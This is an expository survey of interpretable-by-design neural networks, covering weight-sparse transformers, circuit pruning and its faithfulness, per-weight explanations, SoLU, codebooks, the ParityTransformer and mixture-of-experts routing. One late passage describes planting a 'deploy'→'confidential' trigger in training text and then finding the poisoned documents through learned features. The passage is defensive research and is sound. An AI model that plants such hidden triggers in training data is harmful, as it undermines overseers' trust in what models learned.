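Gao and colleagues start from an architecture close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and train it on Python code written by two later OpenAI models. Most of their networks have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide.

In each training step, a standard optimiser, AdamW, first adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, as it would in a dense network. The training program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the limit allowed two, the program would keep 0.9 and −0.7. Every matrix, including the embedding matrix, ends up with the same fraction of nonzero entries.

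The optimiser still updates a zeroed weight at the next step, and the weight stays nonzero if the update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as their strengths.

Gao and colleagues tighten the limit gradually because they found that networks learn better this way. The number of nonzero weights falls linearly from all of them to the target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest networks. A matrix with 4 million entries and a target of 1 in 1,000 would have about 2 million nonzero entries a quarter of the way through training and 4,000 from the halfway point on.

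The networks also have mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, the network keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Adding a little activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much made the networks perform worse at a given level of interpretability.

The network deliberately includes one dense part, a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Each entry adjusts the score of one possible next token based only on the current token. The table improves the loss and frees the sparse weights from memorising common pairs. It is also easy to read despite its size, because every entry has the same simple meaning.

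### Cutting out the circuit for one task

Even a sparse network has far too many connections to read in full, so Gao and colleagues extract a circuit for each of their 20 Python tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations. One task requires the model to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python code adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`.

The extraction gives each node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays frozen at its average over the training text. An optimiser adjusts these numbers, while leaving the network's weights alone, to minimise

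$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $c$ sets how heavily each extra node counts. A switch that is either on or off has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. It then searches for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, and rescales the outputs of the pruned network to correct its overall confidence. The best settings differ between tasks, and Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find them.

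The same nodes stay on for every prompt and every token. As Gao and colleagues stressed when they announced the work, a circuit therefore describes how the network does a task in general, whereas some other methods produce a separate explanation for each prompt.

### The circuit that closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Given code such as `print("hello`, the model must predict whether `")` or `')` comes next. An opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token, so at the end of the string the model needs to look back to that token and identify the type of quotation mark.

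In the first MLP layer, one neuron (the "quote detector") responds to whether a token opens a string, and another (the "quote type classifier") responds to which kind of quotation mark the token contains.

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type classifier |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive |
| `('` | positive | negative |
| Most other tokens | near zero | near zero |

The rest of the computation happens in a single attention head in a much later layer, which uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head's query at the last token is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends to wherever the detector fired, whatever the string contains.

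Suppose that the query times the key comes to 8 at the opening token and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Softmax, the function that turns such scores into shares of attention, gives the opening token a share of

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 20 \times e^{0}} = \frac{2981}{3001} \approx 0.99$$

The head therefore copies almost all of the classifier's value to the last position. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

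According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and uses five channels of the residual stream. One tally that fits this description has four edges from the two channels that carry the opening tokens to the two neurons; two from the neurons to a separate channel each; two from those channels to the attention head, which reads one as its key and the other as its value; and one from the head to the fifth channel.

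Gao and colleagues report that this circuit performs the task almost perfectly with every other node frozen, and that deleting its nodes from the intact network ruins the network's performance. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32 presumably do something on other inputs, but they are few enough to check by hand. Across all of the training text, one of the nodes at the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example because the pattern is so clear, and say that not all nodes are this clear.

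The circuit for variable types is messier. One head copies the variable's name onto the token where the code defines it as a set or a string. When the name appears again, a later head matches it against that copy and retrieves the type. This is close to the induction circuit, except that the first head copies a variable name instead of the previous token. In this case at least, the sparse network learned a mechanism that researchers already knew from dense networks.

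### How much smaller the circuits are

On average across the 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. This ratio was similar whether the circuits had to perform the tasks only roughly or very accurately.

Some of that gap could come from counting edges rather than nodes. If 15 nodes each feed the same 15 others, they have 225 edges. Deleting 15 of every 16 edges at random leaves about 14, but a reader still has the same 30 nodes to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in image classifiers after deleting 70% or 90% of their weights. The circuits had no fewer nodes, and they had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights only because the networks did.

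A replication that counted nodes suggests there is more to the result than this. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories. On two tasks about choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one for the same task loss. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The comparison is rough because Drori did not match the models' nonzero parameter counts, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

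Gao and colleagues also varied the size and sparsity of their networks, to see whether a bounded network can improve with scale.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider network, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

Removing more weights from a network of fixed width makes it more interpretable but less capable. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability. Training on more text lowered the loss but made the circuits larger, and so harder to interpret.

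Making sparse models wider has helped only up to a point. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was hard to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They repeated this in the version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, and Barez and colleagues still listed it as an open problem that November. By comparison, the smallest Gemma 3 model has 270 million parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with similar capability.

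The one-layer transformer that connects "IN" to "utions" may help explain why. It has only 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions and features separately gives about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70% of these raised the loss by only 0.01, but left about 100 million. A better choice of features might make that number much lower. But if untangling a tiny dense network takes anything like that many connections, a readable network with tens of millions of them may not be able to do very much.

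The sparsest networks look less interpretable by another measure, which is whether an on/off switch can replace a node without harming the task. If it can, a person only has to explain when the node is on; otherwise, the node's exact strength matters too. Gao and colleagues found that such replacements generally worked better in networks with more total parameters and in networks that kept more nonzero weights. Making weights sparser therefore shrinks the circuits but makes their nodes harder to treat as simply on or off. In the circuit that counts brackets, for example, a node's strength carries information.

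### Reading a failure off a circuit

In this task, the model has to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket marks it in three channels of the residual stream, and a head in an early layer combines these marks into one value. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs an average:

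$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens so far}}$$

A head in a later layer turns the signal into a decision using an attention sink, a learned quantity that absorbs the head's attention unless the signal is strong enough to outweigh it. When the signal outweighs the sink, the head pushes the model towards outputting two brackets.

Understanding this mechanism makes it possible to predict which inputs will fool the model. If the threshold were 0.15, the model would get both kinds of list right after 10 tokens, when a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2. After 40 tokens, the nested list's two brackets would give only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues call this context dilution. Long nested lists did make the full, unpruned sparse model choose a single bracket,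 and its errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Gao and colleagues could also make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. This doesn't prove that they count brackets in the same way, because a small model might fail on long lists for other reasons. But an attention head always outputs a weighted average, so any transformer can easily end up wrongly dividing by the length of the text. Limiting connections made this weakness easier to find but did nothing to prevent it, and the sparse model was as vulnerable as the dense ones.

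A tester might have found the same problem just by trying long lists, but with the circuit, the researchers could work out which inputs to try and why they would work, without searching through possible attacks. Gao and colleagues first simplified the circuit by hand, removing a redundant attention layer and the final MLP layer and rescaling one node to make up for each. The parts they left out include 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task.

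### Circuits that the full network does not use

The bracket circuit led to correct predictions about the whole network, but Drori found several circuits from this kind of pruning that cannot be trusted to do so.

In one test, Drori used a nonsense task. Normally, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is Mia. Drori changed the target to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, a pattern no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the right answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few enough that a researcher could easily have accepted the nonsense circuit as a discovery.

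This can happen because choosing which nodes to freeze is a form of training. Freezing a node shifts the output slightly, and an optimiser that can freeze any of thousands of nodes can combine those shifts into behaviour the network never had. Earlier researchers got good performance on vision tasks by masking networks with random weights.

Drori then compared nodes before and after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, while in the full model the same head attended strongly to the character's name. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond to names. Another node fired negatively on female names in the pruned model but positively on male names in the full one. A third detected questions only after pruning. Labels based on how these nodes behaved in the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

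The most practical test concerned prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In every prompt that Drori used for pruning, the two names had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed with either of two rules:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name

If both characters are male, the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 got almost all the same-gender prompts wrong, which means they used the second rule. A researcher who ran the pruning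 only once might have reached either explanation.

Part of the trouble comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer processes it. Suppose the evidence for the right answer has a strength of 2 in a stream of size 10. Normalising divides 2 by 10 to give 0.2. If pruning cuts the evidence to 0.4 but also shrinks the stream to 0.8, the result is 0.5, so the circuit looks more confident than the full network. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits handled same-gender prompts better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction does not solve the problem.

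These tests show that a small circuit's ability to perform a task does not establish that the network performs it the same way. They also weaken the 16-fold result, since Gao and colleagues measured it with much the same kind of pruning, and nobody yet knows how large the gap would be if the circuits in both kinds of model had to be equally faithful. Drori states explicitly that the tests provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself simplifies a network.

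The tests also apply less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori set removed activations to zero instead of their average because that gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting their circuits damaged the full network. Their bracket circuit also predicted the full network's errors on inputs unlike those used for pruning, where many of Drori's circuits failed. But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely, which they chose because they looked simple.

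They also did not claim that their circuits were completely faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values that it takes on other inputs, which should make no difference if the node really is irrelevant. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass than one that freezes nodes at their averages. A reply to Drori's post suggests another test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to remove and which to leave working. A circuit that depends on discarded nodes cancelling one another out would fail, because the adversary could remove one and leave the other.

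### Deleting weights from a finished network

Deleting most of the weights in an ordinary trained network often does little harm. If sparse weights were enough to simplify a network, this pruning would make special training unnecessary. Zhang tested this on vision transformers, using a version of the pruning test that corrects for several of the problems above.

For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for the nodes that reproduce the network's decisions about that object, including its mistakes. The test prevents normalisation from magnifying what remains after pruning, and compares circuits only when they match their original networks equally well.

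In the dense network, an average circuit contained 15% of the nodes, or roughly 11,000. Circuits in the networks with 70% or 90% of their weights deleted were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They would have looked smaller without the correction for normalisation. The weights became more modular, separating more cleanly into groups of closely connected neurons, but this did not make decisions simpler to explain.

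Zhang also tested whether these circuits mattered by deleting weights, which harmed the network's performance on each kind of object. Restoring the deleted weights inside an object's circuit undid most of the harm for that object, while restoring the same number elsewhere helped far less.

Zhang's networks are not exactly comparable to Gao and colleagues', because the sparsest keep 1 weight in 10 rather than about 1 in 1,000. They also have no more neurons than the original, whereas Gao and colleagues get their best results by making networks wider. Zhang did retrain the networks after deleting weights, so they had some opportunity to adapt. The most likely explanation for the different results is that a network's computation becomes simpler only if it learns under a severe limit on its weights and has extra neurons to use. Applying Zhang's test to networks that were sparse throughout training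 would show whether this is right.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problems of pruning by studying individual weights instead of looking for circuits. They ask whether it is possible to describe briefly when a single weight matters, across all text of the kind the model was trained on.

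The researchers set one weight to zero and record where the network's predictions change. A language model reads the passages where they change most and writes up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions. The rule for one weight in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues was "the current token is `import` or `from`".

To test a rule, they switch the weight back on only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They call this share the recovery. They then switch it on everywhere else instead, and call the share that returns the inverse. The score is

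$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

For the `import` weight, recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%, a perfect score. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. With that limit, a rule that picks tokens at random could score at most about 0.5, because it would recover a share of performance equal to the share of tokens it covers.

Some rules could pass by luck on one piece of text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score each rule again on ten samples the language model has not seen. The strictest count includes a weight only if its average score is reliably high across all ten.

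| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All of these are percentages of nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column of the results. The most useful comparison in the study is between Drori's sparse and dense models, because Drori trained both on the same stories. On the strictest count, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is more than six times the dense model's. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but didn't change the order of the four models.

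Individual weights can also reveal structure inside a neuron that seems to do one thing. A neuron in the Gao model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation for those verbs, while others lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed".

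Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros need none, so most parameters could be called interpretable, but counting the zeros makes the model seem better understood than it is. Some of the unexplained weights probably have a clear role that the rules can't express. The rules use only nearby tokens, so they cannot test whether a phrase refers to a person. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule about the current token alone scored −0.98, while a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

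A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what it does in those contexts. For example, someone who knew that a weight matters after `import` would still not know whether it helps the model name a common library or a malicious one.

The test also favours networks with few weights. A dense layer can spread one function over hundreds of weights, each of which makes almost no difference by itself, so removing them one at a time would reveal very little. The dense models had hardly any weights with a large individual effect, while about a quarter of such weights in the sparse models had reliable explanations. The low score for Pythia is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that most neurons in a much larger dense model have one main function, because a neuron can respond to something recognisable even if none of the thousands of weights feeding it can be explained on its own.

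## Limiting how many units are active at once

Weight sparsity limits which neurons can affect one another. A designer can instead leave the connections dense and limit how many units are active on each token. If only 20 of a layer's 4,000 neurons are active, someone explaining the layer's output on that token can ignore the other 3,980, because a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream. The connections of the 20 active neurons are still as hard to trace as those in any dense network.

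The limit should help most when the layer is wide. If a layer has only 100 units and five may be active, the network probably has to reuse units for unrelated features. With 30,000 units, it has room to give many more features their own unit. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how width and activation sparsity affect small transformers that predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess suits this test because anyone can check what a neuron ought to detect, such as a knight on a particular square. For each property of the board, the researchers took the score of the neuron that detected it best, where 1 is perfect, and averaged these scores.

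A network whose MLP layers were 16 times as wide as the stream scored 0.53. A sparse autoencoder attached to a network with layers four times as wide as the stream scored 0.45, with a similar total number of parameters. Limiting the number of active neurons usually raised the score further, especially in larger networks, but the strictest limits were not always the best.

Limiting how many units are active does not force each unit to have a single meaning, even in a wide layer. A reply to the forum post *Interpretable by Construction* gives an example in which one unit alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". As with the red and blue neurons that also represent purple, studying one unit at a time would not reveal the third meaning. Training favours such codes because they fit more features into the same units. The post's author, whose experimental network allows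 up to 12 active units per layer, suggested checking whether pairs of units fire together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. That might detect the "bird" code, but it would also flag pairs of units whose separate meanings often occur together, such as "dog" and "lead".

### Softmax linear units and codebook features

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage neurons from being active together by changing the nonlinear function in each MLP. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share of the whole layer:

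$$\text{SoLU}(x_i) = x_i \times \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer of four neurons with inputs 4, 1, 1 and 1, the neuron with input 4 outputs 3.48 and the others output 0.04 each. If all four inputs are 4, each neuron outputs only 1, so a neuron has much more effect when it fires alone.

The researchers examined 300 neurons from models with this function and 300 from ordinary models, at five sizes up to 50 billion parameters, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. They quickly found a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons from models with the function, compared with 35% from ordinary models.

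On its own, the function made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller, and the effect was worse in larger models. An extra normalisation step after the function restored performance, but it may also have brought back some of the superposition. When no neuron is strongly active, normalisation scales up the faint activations that the function had suppressed, so the network can still use them to represent other features. The researchers suspected that these features were harder to find than they would be in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the strong activations could wrongly think they understood the whole layer.

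Codebook features, which Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman introduced in 2023, impose a stricter limit. At each layer, the network replaces the activations with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook, and passes on nothing else. Nobody has to specify in advance what each vector represents, and many turn out to represent recognisable concepts. But in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of such designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note that the results come from small models and few tasks. A large codebook also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the network has to store every vector and compare its activations with each one.

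### Computing directions from index bits

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid most of these extra parameters in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their ParityTransformer is a GPT-2-style model with a bottleneck in front of every MLP. The largest version has 1.3 billion parameters and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, and each bottleneck keeps 48 of more than 32,000 features active. Learned vectors for detecting that many features and writing them back would add about 3.2 billion parameters across the model's 24 layers, more than the rest of the model contains.

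The ParityTransformer computes each feature's direction from the feature's number whenever it needs it, instead of storing these vectors. Every entry in the direction is either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. To find the sign at one position, the program counts the ones in a subset of the number's binary digits that is fixed for that position. The sign is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. It has two ones among its first and third digits, so its sign is positive at a position that uses those digits. It has a single one among its first and second digits, so its sign is negative at a position that uses those. The program stores only which digits each position uses, which takes 22 bits per position.

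The directions must be nearly perpendicular, or active features would interfere with one another. The overlap between two of these sign patterns depends only on the number of positions $\Delta$ at which they differ:

$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{2\Delta}{d}$$

Two patterns that differ at exactly half of their positions are perpendicular. Mack and colleagues chose the subsets of digits with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, which an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had suggested to them. They proved that no two directions can overlap by more than

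$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d} = \frac{2}{45.25} + \frac{1}{2048} \approx 0.0442 + 0.0005 \approx 0.045$$

This means any two patterns differ at between 979 and 1,069 of the 2,048 positions. The first 2,048 features each read just one number in the stream, and they also stay within the bound. For comparison, neighbouring features in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found overlap by 0.31.

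The bound applies to pairs of features, but 48 are active at once. If all 48 had equal strength and the other 47 overlapped with one of them as much as possible in the same direction, the total interference would be 2.1 times that feature's own strength. Overlaps with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving interference of around 0.15 times its strength, so the network's features are usually distinguishable, although the proof alone does not guarantee this.

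The directions don't depend on the training data. Mack and colleagues work from the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if the network can use only a few at a time.

### Searching from parent to child

Computing directions cheaply still leaves the problem of finding the active ones. Instead of scoring every feature, the ParityTransformer searches a fixed hierarchy from the top. A smaller model with three levels shows how this works:

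1. It scores all 1,024 features at the top level and keeps the best 16.
2. Each of these has 256 children, so it scores 4,096 features at the next level and keeps 32.
3. It scores the 8,192 children of those 32 and keeps 64.

The search scores about 13,000 of the more than 130,000 features. A child's direction is its parent's direction with a fixed set of signs flipped, so the program can score every parent's children with the same matrix, which is the kind of work AI chips do fastest.

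Because a feature can be active only if one of its parents is, the search can miss a feature that matches the stream well. Mack and colleagues generated the hierarchy at random, so training has to give parents and children related meanings. In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features stopped firing. The researchers solved this by scoring each feature relative to its own recent average. They also found that a feature's positive and negative activations usually had unrelated meanings, so they count each as a separate feature.

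The network adds the chosen features together and passes the sum to the MLP as its only input, so no information can reach the MLP without appearing among the active features. This is the design's main advantage over a sparse autoencoder, which approximates activations that the network still uses in full. Attention still reads the full residual stream, because a bottleneck there made the features harder to interpret. A person can see exactly which features entered the MLP, but the MLP is still dense, so they have to work out what its thousands of neurons did with those features.

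### The cost of the ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens and compared them with dense models whose validation loss was within about 1% of theirs. The total overhead is the extra training text multiplied by the extra time per token.

| Parameters | Text for ParityTransformer | Text for dense model | Extra text | Extra time per token | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
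| 1.3 billion | 20 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8× |
| 0.2 billion | 20 billion tokens | 2.1 billion tokens | 9.4× | 1.47× | 14× |

Mack and colleagues give the overhead for the 1.3-billion-parameter model as 8 to 14 times, but the upper figure matches the measurements for the smaller model. Both figures are far below the 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse transformers. Most of the overhead comes from slower learning, which also means that the design needs much more training text. The bottleneck itself accounts for little of the overhead, making the large model 1.22 times as slow as a dense one. A bottleneck that stored and scored every feature would have made it 3.15 times as slow.

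The true overhead is probably higher. A dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3.0 billion tokens gets only about two tokens per parameter, far short of the usual 20. The same compute could train a dense model with about 440 million parameters on about 9 billion tokens, which should reach a lower loss. A dense model could therefore match the ParityTransformer with less compute than the one in the comparison used. For the smaller size, Mack and colleagues stopped the dense model before the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls and the loss usually drops quickly. A large dense model that they stopped in the same way had needed 6.8 billion tokens, while one that completed its schedule needed 3.0 billion.

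The overhead looks smaller at the larger size, which would be encouraging if it continued. But two sizes with differently trained baselines can't establish a trend.

### Results against sparse autoencoders

The large ParityTransformer slightly outperformed its dense counterpart on three standard tests of language ability. Most of the interpretability tests used another version, which Mack and colleagues had also trained for more distinct features and a more accurate bottleneck. That version scored lower than the dense model on two of the three language tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 26% and the dense model scored 29%.

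The researchers compared this version with two kinds of sparse autoencoder they had trained on dense models. In sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802 and the autoencoders 0.786 and 0.769. It also showed almost no feature absorption, a common fault in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" might not fire on "snake" because the autoencoder has a separate snake feature. The hierarchy may help, since a child can fire only along with a parent.

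The autoencoders scored 0.859 and 0.891 on automated interpretation, against 0.796 for the ParityTransformer. Automated interpretation tests whether a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature fires. This result counts against the idea that features the network has to use will also be the easiest to describe. But the test is not very reliable. Mack and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well on transformers with random weights, which contain no learned computation, as on trained ones.

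Tests that change the features give a more direct measure of control. In one task, the goal is to change a model's prediction after "The nurse said that" from "she" to "he" with as few feature edits as possible. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on this and two other tasks. Its lead was smallest on a task that depends mainly on attention, which the bottleneck does not limit. But one edit in the ParityTransformer could replace an active feature with a different one, while an autoencoder needed two edits to turn one feature off and another on. This difference in counting may explain at least part of the advantage.

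Mack and colleagues also steered the models towards 100 concepts, such as religion and war, by strengthening related features while the models wrote. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer scored about 0.23 for presence of the concept, compared with 0.18 for the dense model with an autoencoder, and its writing stayed fluent under stronger steering. Both scores are very low, so neither method changed the text much. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at one, because each worked better that way.

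A smaller ParityTransformer did about as well as autoencoders on a more practical problem, finding planted documents. The researchers taught it to write "confidential" after "deploy" by planting the pair in its training text, then used its features to search for 100 planted documents among 12,800 clean ones. Precision was low with both kinds of feature, but the ParityTransformer had the advantage of not requiring a separately trained autoencoder for each layer.

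### What a router limits

A mixture of experts is already a wide layer in which only some neurons can be active at once. Yang and colleagues show this by treating all the experts' neurons as one large MLP. In their chess models, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each form a layer of 16,384 neurons. The router picks two experts for each token, so at most 4,096 neurons can be active per token.

The router does not limit how many neurons are active inside the experts it picks. With GELU, a smooth activation function that rarely outputs exactly zero, an average of 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in those experts were active. Replacing GELU with ReLU, which often outputs exactly zero, reduced the average to 166.

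Using more, smaller experts can make the router's limit more informative. In image classifiers, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that as the number of experts rose, each one came closer to affecting a single class of image. Monet, the language model in *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), has 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing them all separately would take far too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. There are 512 versions of each half, which combine into 512 × 512 experts, and doubling the number of versions of each half quadruples the number of experts.

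Monet performed slightly worse than dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The better of its two designs averaged 51.1% across eight benchmarks at 4.1 billion parameters, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion. The gap was about the same in models a fifth of that size. But Park and colleagues report that they could remove Monet's knowledge of particular subjects or programming languages by switching off groups of experts, without harming its general performance.

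Their examples of single experts are less convincing. One expert, which they label "Chemical Compounds", responds to the letters in HClO and SO2, but also to "Formula F1 and Formula F2" in a passage that seems to compare nutritional products. The expert may detect something closer to letters in formula-like names, which a person who trusted the label would not expect.

Yang and colleagues propose MoE-X, which has a few large experts but limits the activity inside them. It uses ReLU, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates this from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the experts first. They compared several designs with the same number of active parameters on chess. They scored the best single neuron for each board property and measured how well the activations could recover the whole board.

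| Chess model | Validation loss | Best single neuron | Whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Almost all of the improvement in single neurons came from using an ordinary mixture of experts, which has four times as many neurons as the dense model. MoE-X made a bigger difference to recovering the board, where ReLU alone raised the score to 0.829 and the special router added only 0.011. But in the dense model ReLU lowered both scores, so limiting activity seems to have helped only when the layer was also wide enough.

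Monet and the softmax linear unit, both designed to be more interpretable, had worse chess scores than the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet scored poorly because its experts share halves and so cannot specialise independently. They conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence. However, the chess score is only one measure, and Anthropic's raters were judging neurons in much larger language models.

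On ordinary text, a small MoE-X model predicted the next token slightly less well than a standard mixture of experts on three of four datasets, and a medium-sized MoE-X model did slightly less well on two of four. Descriptions of the small model's neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2. Descriptions of the medium-sized model's neurons were more accurate, but the autoencoder in that comparison came from the small GPT-2.

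### Whether experts specialise in readable ways

An expert is convenient to study only if a person can recognise what it does. Herbst and colleagues found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones, and they argue that whole experts specialise in narrow tasks. They gave a language model the 20 passages on which an expert changed the residual stream most and had it write a one-sentence label. Another model then used the label to pick out passages on which the expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1 on this test. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

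Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts to test the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE. According to its label, for instance, one expert should be active on the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the tested expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per layer on each token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. On prompts meant for other experts, the router left the tested expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it picked experts at random. The difference between the two sets of prompts suggests that the labels predict routing, but it is weaker evidence of what an expert computes once it has a token.

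Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that people can make much sense of routing. A router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, so tokens with similar streams get similar scores and usually go to the same experts. Tokens with very different streams can also go to the same experts. On this account, specialisation reflects how the network arranges its internal states, and understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding those states.

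Several of their results are hard to reconcile with simple labels for experts. When different models answered the same maths question, their use of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. The experts that handled a prompt did not predict which ones would handle the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes used almost the same experts, yet experts that were idle while the model read the prompt still mattered once it started writing.

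*RouterInterp* (ICML 2026) proposes that each expert specialises in a collection of separate narrow features, which would explain much of this evidence. For example, an expert that handles closing brackets, French months and enzyme names would look highly specialised on any one of these, but a label based on its 20 strongest passages could easily miss the other two. If this is right, experts are polysemantic in much the same way as neurons.

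People may still be able to control a model through its experts without fully understanding them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites work in which switching off individual experts reliably changed a model's behaviour. It also cites a claim that sparse routing spreads knowledge more widely than a dense network does, which would make individual facts harder to find.

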